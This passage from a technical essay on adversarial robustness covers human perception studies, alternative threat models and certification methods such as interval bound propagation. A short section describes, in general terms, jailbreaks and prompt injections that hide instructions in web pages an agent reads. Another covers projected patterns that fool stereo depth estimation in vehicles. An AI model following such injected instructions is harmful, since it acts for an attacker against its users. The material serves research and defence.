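The L0 result is the clearest. Editing about 35 of a digit's 784 pixels was enough to turn it into another digit, and participants were nearly as confident about the new digits (4.19 on a five-point scale) as about the unaltered ones. Under L2 and Chebyshev distance, confidence fell to about 3, which suggests that many participants struggled to recognise anything. If nobody can read an image, it no longer has a true label, so no answer from the network would be clearly right.

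These bounds are much larger than those in today's benchmarks. A Chebyshev bound of 0.1 allows 25 grey levels, three times the usual 8, and an L2 bound of 6 is twelve times the usual 0.5. The study shows that a fixed bound can contain both harmless and misleading images, but not whether the benchmark bounds do. Sharif and colleagues acknowledge that lower thresholds might make it impossible to fool people, but add that attacks might then also fail to fool the network.

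### When people first notice a change

People can notice an alteration to an image long before it changes how they label the image. In *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?*, Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2019) looked for the point at which people first notice an alteration. They were responding to the field's habit of using pixel norms in attacks. Of the 32 papers they surveyed, 27 did so, half of them because other papers had.

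Participants saw photographs of a panda, a macaw and a cat, each 299 pixels square. They pressed an arrow key to strengthen a perturbation step by step and stopped when the picture first looked different from the original. The ten perturbations for each photograph were two standard attacks and eight simple patterns, such as a rectangle or scattered dots. Of the 68 people who enrolled, 42 passed all four attention checks, and the analysis uses only their answers.

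If people judged similarity by a norm, all the barely visible changes to one photograph would have about the same length in that norm. They did not:

| Norm | Photograph | Perturbations | Median length when first noticed, in grey levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chebyshev | Cat | 8-by-12 rectangle / 101-by-101 rectangle | 35 / 12 |
| L2 | Macaw | Projected gradient descent / every value moved towards mid-grey | 1,049 / 4,402 |
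| L1 | Panda | Scattered dots / fast gradient sign method | 8,928 / 1,068,581 |

The L1 figure for the fast gradient sign method works out to four grey levels for each of the 268,203 values, which is the usual ImageNet bound. Many participants never noticed a change to the red channel of a single pixel, even when it reached 128 levels, which is 32 times the Chebyshev distance of the visible change made by the fast gradient sign method.

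To rule out the norms they had not measured, Sen and colleagues changed 288 red values on the cat, either scattered at random or placed around the eyes. A perturbation that changes s values by the same amount a has length $a\,s^{1/p}$, so for a given a, the two perturbations have equal length under every p. If one of these norms matched human perception, people would notice both perturbations at the same a. The median participant noticed the scattered changes at 62 grey levels and the ones around the eyes at 37. No choice of p can account for that difference, because the length does not depend on where in the picture the changes fall.

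Changing more of an image can even make the change harder to see. On the panda, people noticed a change to a central square at an average of 6.5 grey levels, but a change to the whole image only at 9.9. Sen and colleagues suspect that people noticed the edge of the square. The data didn't fit SSIM, the distance between network features or the earth mover's distance either. The last of these measures how much brightness has to move to turn one image into the other. The rarely used L3 norm fit best, but it still varied a lot. The study covers only three photographs, and participants could always go back to the original, which a person inspecting a suspicious image usually cannot do.

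### How visible the usual bounds are

In *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, Redgrave and Czajka (2025) asked 330 people which photographs of birds had been altered. Each participant saw ten photographs in five versions each, one unaltered and four attacked at Chebyshev bounds of 1/255, 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255. Participants almost always missed the smallest changes, but they identified the altered images more than half the time at 4/255 and over 80% of the time at 8/255.

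Redgrave and Czajka conclude that perturbations of 8/255 may be too noticeable to count as successful adversarial examples. This follows if the attacker has to escape a human inspector, but the definition requires only that the label still hold. The survey did not test that, because it did not have participants identify the bird in the picture.

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting*, found much lower detection rates at the same bound. Their attack makes commercial chatbots describe a different picture from the one they receive. Participants judged 50 images, half of them altered, and knew that some had been altered. They flagged 27.4% of the altered images at 8/255 and 42% at 16/255. They correctly judged 93.1% and 98% of the unaltered images to be unaltered, so their overall accuracy was about 60% and 70%, compared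 with 50% for guessing.

The gap between 27% and over 80% is too large to put down to chance, and several differences could explain it. Redgrave and Czajka's participants had studied examples of strong and weak perturbations, and they saw every photograph in five versions, which made comparison easier. The attacks also leave different patterns. A detection rate therefore applies only to a particular attack and viewing task, as well as a particular bound.

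A second experiment by Zhao and colleagues compares four attacks at the same Chebyshev bound, 16/255. Ten people each saw 40 images, ten from each attack. The researchers told them that half the images were altered, although all were, and asked them to pick the 20 that looked most altered.

| Attack | Average change per value, in grey levels | Share picked as altered |
|---|---|---|
| AnyAttack | 13.8 | 84% |
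| SSA-CWA | 15.0 | 54% |
| M-Attack-V2 | 9.7 | 32% |
| M-Attack | 7.7 | 30% |

Everybody picked half the images, so these shares had to average 50%. They rank the attacks but do not measure how often people would detect each one. SSA-CWA's changes were slightly larger than AnyAttack's on average and had a greater L2 length, but people picked its images far less often. Neither the shared Chebyshev bound nor the other two norms predict which attack looks worse.

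Perceptual measures are a cheaper alternative to human studies. In *RAID*, Eddoubi, Ricker and colleagues (2025) built a set of 216,000 attacked images for testing detectors of AI-generated pictures, and compared each image with its original using SSIM and LPIPS. LPIPS measures distance with a neural network trained to match human judgements of similarity.

| Chebyshev bound | LPIPS (0 if identical) | SSIM (1 if identical) |
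|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 0.09 | 0.85 |
| 16/255 | 0.24 | 0.63 |
| 32/255 | 0.40 | 0.47 |

Eddoubi and colleagues do not call any of these changes imperceptible, because a low measured distortion does not show that people would miss it. SSIM is also a poor measure of content. Sharif and colleagues found a score of 0.95 for two portraits with different faces, but only 0.36 for the slightly moved horse and its original. By that measure, moving the horse changed the image more than an average attack at 32/255 does. Even the most distorted images in RAID keep their correct labels, because the label depends on whether a generator made the picture.

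### Robust networks that keep the old label

The usual adversarial examples show that a network is too sensitive, because its answer changes when the true label does not. A network can also be too insensitive, giving the same answer for an input whose true label has changed. Tramèr and colleagues (2020) studied such inputs in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* and called them invariance-based adversarial examples.

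They worked on MNIST because it was the only dataset on which networks had achieved strong robustness to bounded perturbations. The bounds used on MNIST are also large. With a Chebyshev bound of 0.4, an attacker can raise a black pixel to 0.4 and lower a white one to 0.6. The attacker can then close the top of a 4 with a line of brightness 0.4 and dim the original strokes to 0.6, which gives a greyish figure that could pass for a 9. At 0.5, the ball around every image includes the same uniformly grey square. A classifier can give that square only one label, so it cannot be robust at this bound on images of every digit.

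Tramèr and colleagues altered images of digits so that a group of people saw one digit and the network reported another. The changes stayed within the bounds that the networks had been trained, or even certified, to withstand. Normally trained networks were less vulnerable to these changes than robust ones. A certificate guarantees that the network's answer stays the same throughout the bound, so a certified network must be wrong when a change within that bound makes people see a new digit.

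*Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019) had already found the same pattern. In its study, 40 people labelled 100 images, half ordinary MNIST digits and half digits altered within a bound on L0 or Chebyshev distance. When the alteration changed the label people gave, the networks that best resisted ordinary adversarial examples matched people's labels least often. Some of this mismatch is unavoidable, because a network that gives the same label to everything within the bound must be wrong about every such image.

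This is a problem for benchmarks, because robust accuracy counts an image as correct only if the network gives the image's original label to every point in the ball. Suppose the balls around 10 of 100 test images each include a point that people would label differently. A classifier that agrees with people about every input scores 90%. One that scores 95% ranks higher on the leaderboard, even though it must disagree with people about a point in at least five of those balls.

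Adversarial training can make the error worse. If people would give a different label to the worst point the training attack finds, the network learns the wrong answer there. Raising ε adds more such points to the ball, so beyond some size, further "robustness" means more wrong answers.

### Small changes that alter what people see

MNIST digits are simple enough for a few strokes to change them. With photographs, it was less obvious that a small perturbation could change what people see. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo used robust networks to look for such perturbations. Their experiment had three steps:

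1. They trained networks to withstand L2 perturbations of length 1, 3 or 10.
2. They searched for perturbations of length up to 30 that changed the networks' answers.
3. They showed the resulting images to people for up to 0.8 seconds and asked what was in them.

The perturbations designed against robust networks also changed people's answers. Random perturbations of length 30 had no effect on those answers, and perturbations designed against normally trained networks had little effect. So a small change can alter human perception if it goes in the right direction, and robust networks are useful for finding that direction. Tests with random noise had overstated how stable human vision is, just as they overstate how robust neural networks are.

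A length of 30 is less than a quarter of the typical distance between two ImageNet photographs, but it is ten times the L2 benchmark bound and nearly five times the length of a change of 4/255 in every value. Spread evenly, it is a change of about 20 grey levels per value. The result therefore does not show that labels change within the usual ImageNet bounds. The short viewing time may also have made people easier to mislead, although *Ironing Out the Squiggles* observes that the published pictures have the same effect on a reader who can look for longer.

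The same essay describes an earlier sign of this. Mądry and colleagues attacked their robust MNIST network under L2, and its accuracy did not collapse until the bound reached about 4. By then the attack was removing part of the loop of a 9 to make a 7 or a 4, or the left side of an 8 to make a 3. The value of 4 probably overstates the network's robustness, since Schott and colleagues later found that the network was not robust under L2. It is also larger than the distance of 3.21 between Goodfellow's 7 and 9, so a ball of that size can include a real digit of another class.

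### The ceiling at 8/255

For the leaderboards, the most important question is whether images keep their true label within the usual CIFAR-10 bound of 8/255. Bartoldson and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, came to this question by asking why robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was so far below ordinary accuracy, which is close to 100%. They fitted formulas that predict robust accuracy from the size of the network and the amount and quality of its training data. Their best network reached about 74% under AutoAttack at that bound. The formulas predict that robust accuracy would rise slowly with further scaling and level off at about 90%.

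They then ran a small study in which people labelled the attacked images that had fooled this network. From the answers, they estimate that human accuracy under the attack would also level off near 90%. They attribute this limit to the attack, which produces some images that no longer match their original labels.

The network failed on about 26% of the test set. If people would label all the other images correctly, their overall accuracy of 90% means that they gave the original label to roughly 60% of the images that fooled the network, and a different label to the other 40%. Most of the network's failures were therefore real mistakes, but a large minority were not clearly mistakes.

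A change of 3% of the brightness range can do this because an attacker can raise one region by eight grey levels and lower its neighbour by eight, which erases any contrast of up to 16 levels between them. In a dark or hazy thumbnail of 32 by 32 pixels, that contrast may be most of what separates an animal from its background. The attack also targeted a robust network, and Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo found that such networks are good at locating changes that matter to people.

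The 90% figure could be too low or too high. Sharif and colleagues' participants labelled only 91% to 93% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly, so some of the missing ten points may be ordinary human error on tiny pictures. But Bartoldson and colleagues' images targeted a network, and an attack aimed at people might find label-changing points in more of the balls. The agreement between the human estimate and the formulas' plateau is suggestive, but the plateau is extrapolated from networks that scored far lower.

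If the estimate is about right, a network that classified images as people do would score around 90% on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard. The current leader's 75.28% is then about 15 points short of the best score worth aiming for, rather than the 25 points that separate it from a perfect score. A score above 90% is still possible in principle, because the classes are far enough apart in Chebyshev distance for a perfectly robust classifier to exist. But that separation is between real photographs, and an attacked image can look like a frog without being close to any photograph of one. A classifier with a perfect score would have to give such an image its original label even though people would now call it a frog.

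Removing the invalid images from the benchmark would not be enough, because attacks compute a new set of images for each network. People would have to label the new images every time somebody submitted a network.

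## Attacks that a pixel bound does not describe

A real attacker may have no reason to stay within a pixel bound. Gilmer and colleagues therefore start from what an attacker can submit rather than from a distance. Within their broad sense of "adversarial example", which covers any input designed to cause a mistake, they distinguish five kinds of constraint:

| Constraint | What the attacker may submit | Example |
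|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable perturbation | A given input, with changes that people cannot detect | They found no convincing one |
| Content-preserving perturbation | A given input, with any changes that keep its content | A pirated broadcast |
| Non-suspicious input | Anything that would seem real to a person | A disguise worn past security guards |
| Content-constrained input | Anything with the required content or function | Spam, malware |
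| Unconstrained input | Anything at all | Unlocking a stolen phone by face recognition |

A distance bound also requires an original input to measure from. The phone thief doesn't have one, and neither does a spammer who writes a message from scratch.

### Attackers who need not be subtle

Suppose someone streams a pay-per-view boxing match to people who have not paid, and an automated system looks for streams that match the original. The viewers want the pirate to succeed, so they will put up with cropping, a wide border or a recording of a television screen, as long as they can follow the fight. Cropping can change most of the pixel values by far more than 8/255, so a detector could withstand every change within that bound and still miss a cropped stream.

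Gilmer and colleagues attacked the MNIST network that Mądry and colleagues had trained to withstand changes of up to 0.3 in Chebyshev distance. They changed the background of each image freely but left the digit and a narrow margin around it untouched. People could still read the digits, but the network's accuracy fell to 0%. A larger bound would not solve this, because a bound large enough to include these images would also include images of other digits.

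An attacker who can choose the image may not have to change it. In what Gilmer and colleagues call the test set attack, the attacker submits ordinary images until the network gets one wrong. Training against bounded attacks can make this attack easier. In *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi, 2020), a normally trained CIFAR-10 network misclassified 5.2% of unchanged images, while one trained against Chebyshev attacks misclassified 13.2%.

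Goodfellow, who co-wrote the paper with Gilmer, disagrees with part of this argument in the paper. He thinks security depends less on how many errors a network has than on whether attackers can find them easily and repeat them. He would choose between networks by estimating how often attacks will happen. Under a Chebyshev attack at 8/255, Laidlaw and colleagues' normal network scored 0% and their other network scored 49.0%. By Goodfellow's approach, the second network is the better choice if more than about 14% of inputs are attacks of this kind.

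### The case for solving the bounded problem first

Goodfellow and colleagues intended bounded perturbations as a toy problem with an easy test, and hoped its solutions would work elsewhere. By 2018 that had not happened. Gilmer and colleagues observed that the best solutions mostly trained networks directly on the bounded attacks, and that these networks did not seem to withstand other kinds of attack.

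Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) defend work on the toy problem of robustness within an Lp ball. In *Position*, a paper on attacks against language models, they describe such robustness as necessary but not sufficient for real robustness. They argue that researchers who cannot solve a small, exactly defined problem have little hope of solving a larger, vaguer one.

Whether a defense must solve the bounded problem depends on the attacker. The pirate can make any small change to the video as well as large ones, so a detector that fails within the bound also fails against the pirate. Someone who puts stickers on a road sign cannot set each pixel of a camera's image separately, so a failure within the bound is only indirect evidence about whether stickers would fool the system.

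Small perturbations are also worth studying for reasons unrelated to attackers. Carlini and colleagues point out that a network that outperforms people on ordinary images can become far less accurate than even the least informed person when the images are perturbed. They regard robustness as a separate measure of progress in machine learning.

### Other limits on the attacker

Researchers have proposed many replacements for the Chebyshev bound. Each one permits some changes and excludes others:

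| Limit | A change it can permit | A change it excludes |
|---|---|---|
| Wasserstein distance | Moving a thin line by one pixel | Brightening the whole image |
| Range of rotations or warps | Turning the picture by 10° | Adding noise |
| Learned perceptual distance (LPIPS) | A slight shift in colour or position | A conspicuous sticker |
| Patch of fixed size | Any picture inside the patch | Any change outside it |
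| Physical pattern | Painting stripes on an object | Editing the camera's image file |
| Edit distance | Misspelling a word | Rewriting the whole message |
| Preserved function | Rewriting a whole program | Changing one byte so that the program crashes |

### Wasserstein distance

The Wasserstein distance is another name for the earth mover's distance, the least work needed to turn one image into another by carrying brightness from pixel to pixel. Wong, Schmidt and Kolter (2019), in *Wasserstein Adversarial Examples via Projected Sinkhorn Iterations*, proposed it as a bound for attacks. After scaling both images so that their values add up to 1, they define the distance as

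$$W(x, z) = \min_{\Pi \ge 0} \sum_{i,j} \Pi_{ij} C_{ij} \quad \text{with} \quad \sum_j \Pi_{ij} = x_i, \;\; \sum_i \Pi_{ij} = z_j,$$

where $\Pi_{ij}$ is the amount of brightness carried from pixel i to pixel j, and $C_{ij}$ is the distance between those pixels. Moving the white stroke from the previous section one pixel to the right costs 1, and moving it ten pixels costs 10, while the Chebyshev distance is 1 in both cases.

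The Wasserstein distance also depends on how the changes are arranged. Suppose an attacker changes every pixel of a uniform mid-grey image, 32 pixels square, by 8/255. If brighter and darker pixels alternate like the squares of a chessboard, the brightness moves only one pixel, and the distance is 0.03. If the left half gets darker and the right half brighter, the brightness moves 16 pixels on average, and the distance is 0.50.

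Wong and colleagues highlight their CIFAR-10 results at a bound of 0.1, equivalent to moving a tenth of the image's brightness by one pixel. A normally trained network's accuracy fell from 94.7% to 3%. The accuracy of a network trained to be provably robust to Chebyshev changes of 2/255 fell only from 66% to 61%, so in this test much of its robustness carried over to the new distance.

Later work showed that this attack was weak. It used an approximate method to return images to the Wasserstein ball. *Stronger and Faster Wasserstein Adversarial Attacks* (Wu, Wang and Yu, 2020) replaced that method with an exact one. At a bound of only 0.005, the new attack reduced a CIFAR-10 network's accuracy to 3.4%, while the earlier attack left it at 65.6%. The 61% figure may therefore also be too high.

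Hu, Salman and colleagues (2020) showed in *Improved Image Wasserstein Attacks and Defenses* that the definition scales every image to the same total brightness, so an image and a dimmed copy of it are at distance zero. Wong and colleagues had trained an MNIST network to withstand Wasserstein attacks, and dividing every pixel value by 30 made it misclassify 86% of the test images. Hu and colleagues therefore required attacks to keep the total brightness the same.

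Wong and colleagues recommended Wasserstein distance partly because it covers familiar changes such as shifts and rotations. However, shifting a whole picture by one pixel produces a Wasserstein distance of 1, ten times their CIFAR-10 bound of 0.1. Hu and colleagues also found that training against Wasserstein attacks gave little protection against shifts and rotations, though it did help against blurring. With a slight blur, their Wasserstein-trained CIFAR-10 network was 69.5% accurate, compared with 35.1% for a normal one.

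### Rotation and warping

A more direct way to study rotations is to limit the angle. The attacker then chooses only one number per image, or three if vertical and horizontal shifts are also allowed, so a program can search the whole range in small steps. Hu and colleagues rotated all the CIFAR-10 test images by the same angle. A normally trained network's accuracy fell from 94.8% to 86.6% at 10° and 64.1% at 20°. An attacker who could choose the worst angle up to 20° for each image would reduce accuracy to 64.1% or lower.

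Warping gives the attacker more freedom, because different parts of the picture can move in different directions. Laidlaw and colleagues tested networks against an established warping attack, as well as one that recolours an image by applying the same colour change to all pixels of the same colour. These are some of their CIFAR-10 results:

| Trained against | No attack | Chebyshev, 8/255 | Warping | Recolouring | All three and L2 |
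|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 94.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Chebyshev | 86.8% | 49.0% | 4.8% | 54.5% | 1.0% |
| Warping | 86.2% | 0.1% | 53.9% | 5.1% | 0.0% |
| Chebyshev, L2, warping and recolouring | 84.0% | 25.7% | 40.0% | 63.8% | 21.4% |
| LPIPS | 71.6% | 28.7% | 64.5% | 67.5% | 27.8% |

The last column gives union accuracy, which also covers an L2 attack with a bound of 1. Chebyshev training protected well against recolouring but hardly at all against warping, and training against warping gave almost no protection against Chebyshev attacks.

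### Learned perceptual distance

The last row comes from training against attacks bounded by LPIPS. To compute this distance, Laidlaw and colleagues feed both images to a neural network and collect the responses of its internal units, scaled by layer, in a long list φ. The distance is

$$d(x, x') = \|\phi(x) - \phi(x')\|_2.$$

Noise, warping and recolouring can all stay within the bound if they barely alter these responses.

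Laidlaw and colleagues checked LPIPS distance against human judgement by showing people two images for a second each, with a quarter-second gap, and asking whether they were the same. They averaged the distance for each type and strength of attack, and these averages had a correlation of 0.94 with the share of people who saw a difference. Sen and colleagues had found that distances between network features fit their participants' judgements poorly. Both findings can be right, because an average over many images can track visibility well even if the distance is unreliable for a single image.

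The network trained against LPIPS attacks had the best result in the last column of the table, even though it never trained on the four attacks used to test it. On a 100-class version of ImageNet, with an attack on JPEG compression added, the best LPIPS-trained network withstood all five attacks on 32.5% of images, compared with 12.3% for a network trained against L2 attacks and 0.5% for one trained against Chebyshev attacks.

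The LPIPS-trained network resisted a broader range of attacks, but on CIFAR-10 it was much less accurate on unchanged images, and its accuracy under the Chebyshev attack was about 20 points lower than the Chebyshev-trained network's. It was also far from robust to LPIPS attacks. The strongest one reduced its accuracy to 9.8%, and reduced the best ImageNet network's accuracy to 2.4%.

Gilmer and colleagues had already pointed out that it is awkward to test neural networks using a similarity measure that is itself based on a neural network. If the network that computes φ has blind spots, two images that look quite different to people could count as close.

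### Distortions absent from training

Each of these limits still describes a fixed set of changes, and an attacker can look for a change outside that set. In 2018, Gilmer and colleagues suggested withholding some families of changes from training and using them only for testing. In *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) built such a test for ImageNet, called ImageNet-UA, which includes four new attacks. They found that existing defences gave little robustness to attacks not used in training.

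Laidlaw and colleagues also averaged each network's accuracy over the attacks it was not trained on. On the 100-class version of ImageNet, the average was 11.3% for the Chebyshev-trained network, 31.5% for the L2-trained one and 46.4% for the better of two trained with LPIPS. But once a test of unforeseen attacks like ImageNet-UA is public, designers can tune their defences to it, and good scores become weaker evidence of how those defences will handle new attacks.

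### Patches and physical patterns

A patch attack confines the changes to one region, such as a sticker, and allows any picture inside it. A 50-by-50 patch covers only 5% of a 224-by-224 photograph, but the Chebyshev distance can reach its maximum of 1. *Beyond ℓp*, a guide to other threat models, explains that attackers optimise a patch over many images, positions and lighting conditions so that it can be reused. A physical pattern must also work despite a printer's limited colours and changes in viewing angle. Physical attackers can make much larger changes than a pixel bound allows, but with less precision.

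The best-known example is a stop sign with stickers that make a network misread it. Gilmer and colleagues doubt that anybody would bother, because knocking the sign over or putting a bag over it is easier, requires no knowledge of machine learning and works on every network. Signs also fall over in the wind, so a self-driving car has to cope with missing signs anyway.

A more recent case concerns the estimation of distance. Some vehicles and robots use stereo cameras, a pair mounted side by side. A nearby object appears in a noticeably different position in the two views, and a distant one in nearly the same position. Software searches for the shift, measured in pixels, that best aligns the views, and calculates the distance from it. *DepthVanish* (2025) explains why repeated patterns interfere with this. If C(x, d) is the mismatch at pixel x for a shift of d, and a pattern repeats every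 s pixels, then

$$C(x, d) \approx C(x, d + ns)$$

for every whole number n, so several shifts fit almost equally well. Suppose that the distance in metres is 350 divided by the shift. An object 7 metres away has a shift of 50 pixels. If it has stripes that repeat every 10 pixels, shifts of 40 and 60 also fit, which correspond to 8.75 and 5.8 metres.

*Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (University of Florida, September 2026) reports tests of this weakness by a team led by Sara Rampazzi, working with two Japanese universities. The team projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle, and an autonomous vehicle's perception system judged part of that vehicle to be closer than it was, by enough to trigger a response such as automatic braking. The researchers found the same weakness in several sensors, conventional algorithms and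 AI models, and a small, well-placed pattern could be enough to cause the error.

Repetition makes a wrong match possible, but the software may still choose the right one. In *DepthVanish*, a simple repeated patch at 7 metres produced an estimate of 7.1 metres. *Cheating Stereo Matching in Full-scale* (2025) used a more elaborate pattern, a camouflage texture covering a whole object. The texture made the object blend into the background and led a driving system to miss obstacles.

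Rampazzi also warns that the problem can arise without an attacker, for example from a striped fence. Gilmer and colleagues' definition of an adversarial example covers the projected checkerboard but not the fence, because nobody designed the fence to cause a mistake. A car that brakes suddenly is dangerous in either case, so Rampazzi's team designed defences that address the ambiguity of repeated patterns. The team added a step to conventional algorithms that recognises these patterns and avoids the wrong match, and modified the AI models to respond differently to them.

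### Text and programs

Text has no pixel values, so a common substitute for an Lp distance is edit distance, the number of character insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one text into another. Changing "free money" to "fr3e m0ney" takes two edits and leaves the message readable. Changing "this offer is now valid" to "this offer is not valid" takes one edit and reverses the meaning. A paraphrase may take a hundred edits without changing the meaning. Edit distance is therefore not a reliable measure of whether the correct label has changed.

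A bound on spelling changes makes sense when real attackers misspell words. Gilmer and colleagues praise work by Sculley, Wachman and Brodley, who noticed that spammers were misspelling words typical of spam and designed a filter to withstand this. The filter could still make mistakes on other messages, but it dealt with an attack that was common at the time.

For malware, the natural rule is that the altered program must still run and cause harm. Gilmer and colleagues criticise two defence papers that instead limit how many of the detector's input features the attacker can change. Malware authors can rewrite as much code as they like, and some already encrypt the harmful part of a program and vary the code that decrypts it, so the result may differ from the original in almost every feature. Requiring the program to keep its function covers these cases, but preserved function is much harder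 to test than a distance, because no general procedure can decide whether two arbitrary programs behave identically.

### Language models

Closeness bounds are also hard to apply to large language models, because developers often want to prevent certain outputs whatever the input. In image classification, an attacker has to stay close to the original image so that the correct answer stays the same. Replacing a photograph of a cat with one of a dog is not an attack, since the correct answer changes too. But if a chatbot should never give instructions for building a bomb, any prompt that obtains them is a successful attack, and there is no original prompt to stay close to.

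Rando and colleagues argue that the lack of a shared bound makes research on language models harder to define and evaluate. Without one, researchers cannot easily compare attacks or defences. Success is also hard to judge, because "harmful" has no formal definition. Researchers often use another language model to judge this, but that model can make mistakes or be manipulated itself. Companies also update their models without notice, so a result may be impossible to reproduce a few months later.

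An attack can have a clear goal but no bound on its input. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads, such as a web page. Researchers can often check directly whether the attack succeeded, for instance by seeing whether the agent sent an email it should not have. But the attacker can write almost anything in the hidden instructions.

Rando and colleagues discuss several replies to their argument:

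- Researchers may have left toy problems behind because they are finally working on real ones. They could define a bounded version for language models, for example by limiting how much of a sentence an attacker may change, but have mostly chosen not to.
- Never producing a certain output might be easier than classifying every image correctly. Rando and colleagues answer that dangerous information can take many forms, so it is difficult to define the forbidden outputs or to test for all of them.
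- Several layers of safeguards may reduce the risk enough in practice. The paper accepts that they help, but warns that complex and secret systems are harder for outsiders to test.
- Newer models are harder to attack than older ones. Rando and colleagues think this may be true on average, but they see little improvement against the strongest attacks.

They think threats that lack a formal definition still deserve attention, because demonstrating a serious weakness in a real system is useful even if nobody can measure the harm exactly. For work that aims at scientific understanding, they recommend smaller problems with precise rules, like those that Lp bounds provided for images.

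The history of image defences supports part of this recommendation. Gilmer and colleagues count 18 defences that later proved less robust than their designers had reported. Critics could show this by producing misclassified images within the stated bound. However, more than a decade of work has not solved the bounded problem, so precise rules for language models might expose weak defences without leading to strong ones.

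## Proving that no adversarial example lies within the bound

An attack that finds nothing may have missed an adversarial example. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) report such a case in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*. They attacked an image of a handwritten eight within a Chebyshev bound of 0.1, using 200 steps of projected gradient descent and ten random restarts, and the network still classified the result as an eight. An exhaustive search then found an image within the same bound that the network classified as a two.

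A certificate rules out adversarial images with a proof that covers every point in the ball at once. Each proof method works much better for some ball shapes than for others, so what researchers can prove depends largely on the metric.

### Local and global robustness

Most certificates concern local robustness, which is robustness around one given input. Kwiatkowska and Zhang (2023), in *When to Trust AI*, define it for an image x with true label y as

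$$C(x') = y \quad \text{for every } x' \text{ with } D(x, x') \le \epsilon.$$

A verifier is a program that tries to prove that no adversarial example lies within the bound. It is sound if everything it proves is true, and complete if it never returns "unknown". Complete verifiers may have to search exhaustively. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) reported that no complete verifier had worked on networks with more than about 100,000 internal units. Incomplete verifiers are faster but fail to certify some robust images. Rounding errors can make a verifier that is sound in theory give wrong answers in practice. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (Le and Cao, 2026) cites a benchmark designed to expose such errors, on which 3% of the verifiers' verdicts were wrong.

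A local certificate covers one image, one metric and one bound. A proof for 8/255 under Chebyshev distance does not rule out adversarial examples at 9/255. It covers L2 perturbations only up to a length of 0.031, a sixteenth of the usual CIFAR-10 bound, unless it is combined with a proof in another norm, as in Croce and Hein's guarantee for every p from 1 upwards. The verifier has to run again for each new image, and if nobody knows the image's true label, it can prove only that the network gives the same answer throughout the ball, and that answer may be wrong.

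Global robustness is a guarantee over all inputs. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen (2024) point out in *Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness* that no useful classifier can satisfy the obvious definition, which requires that no input change class under a perturbation of size ε. If a network gives at least two different answers, there is a boundary between them, and an input just on one side has neighbours on the other.

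They therefore consider only inputs on which the network is confident, where its highest score exceeds the next by at least δ. Their verifier looks for the smallest δ at which every such input keeps its class when perturbed. In one test, the perturbation blackened a 3-by-3 square in the middle of an MNIST image, and the verifier found the exact confidence above which this could never turn a "2" into a "3". The result covers every image of that size, including static, because nobody has a formal description of which images are meaningful. On small networks, the verifier could not always find the exact δ within three hours, but the gap between its upper and lower limits on δ averaged 1.9, compared with 154.7 for an existing verifier.

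### Interval bound propagation

Interval bound propagation suits the Chebyshev ball because the ball is a box. The method passes the range of each input value through the network one layer at a time. Suppose that a layer's inputs have midpoints μ and half-widths r. If the layer multiplies them by a weight matrix W and adds b, its outputs have

$$\mu' = W\mu + b, \qquad r' = |W|\,r,$$

where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. A ReLU unit never decreases as its input rises, so applying it to both ends of a range gives the new range. Gowal and colleagues put the cost at about two ordinary passes through the network.

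Here is the calculation for a network with two inputs and two hidden neurons. The network classifies an input correctly when its margin, the true class's score minus the other class's score, is positive. The input is (0.6, 0.4) and ε is 0.1.

| Quantity | Value at the input | Computed range |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0.6 | 0.5 to 0.7 |
| x₂ | 0.4 | 0.3 to 0.5 |
| h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) | 1.0 | 0.8 to 1.2 |
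| h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) | 0.2 | 0 to 0.4 |
| Margin = h₁ − h₂ − 0.5 | 0.3 | −0.1 to 0.7 |

The range for the margin includes negative values, so the method cannot certify the input, even though the input is robust. Within the ball, h₁ − h₂ equals 2x₂, so the margin never falls below 2 × 0.3 − 0.5 = 0.1. The error comes from treating h₁ and h₂ as independent. The method's lower bound combines h₁ = 0.8, which requires x₁ = 0.5, with h₂ = 0.4, which requires x₁ = 0.7. The possible pairs (h₁, h₂) form a square standing on one corner, with half the area of the box the method uses. For this network, the method can certify only bounds below 0.075, half the true limit of 0.15.

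In a deep network the excess accumulates because each layer starts from a box that is already too large. Linear bound propagation reduces the excess by tracking how each neuron depends on the inputs. In the example, x₁ would cancel and the method would give the exact minimum of 0.1. The method becomes inexact when a ReLU's input can be either negative or positive, because it then replaces the ReLU with one straight line above it and another below. If the input ranges from −1 to 3, the upper line gives 0.75 at an input of zero, where the ReLU outputs 0.

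Intervals approximate an L2 ball much less closely than an L∞ ball. The smallest box containing the usual CIFAR-10 L2 ball of radius 0.5 lets every value move by half the pixel range at once, so its corners are at an L2 distance of 27.7 from the original image.

Gowal and colleagues found that training can make the intervals much tighter. They computed the worst scores that the intervals allowed and trained the network to classify correctly even with those scores, raising ε slowly from zero. The resulting networks had a proven accuracy of 92.0% on MNIST at a bound of 0.3 and 32.0% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. These figures do not depend on the intervals alone, because the researchers also used a complete verifier with a limit of ten minutes per image. On ImageNet, shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels, proven accuracy was only 6.1% at a bound of 1/255.

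### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing needs no information about a network's internal structure. Cohen and colleagues add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every value of an image, have a network f classify many noisy copies, and take the most common answer. This procedure is itself a classifier, g, and the certificate applies to g rather than to f. If f gives the most likely class with probability $p_A$ and the runner-up with probability $p_B$, then g's answer is the same for every perturbation with an L2 length below

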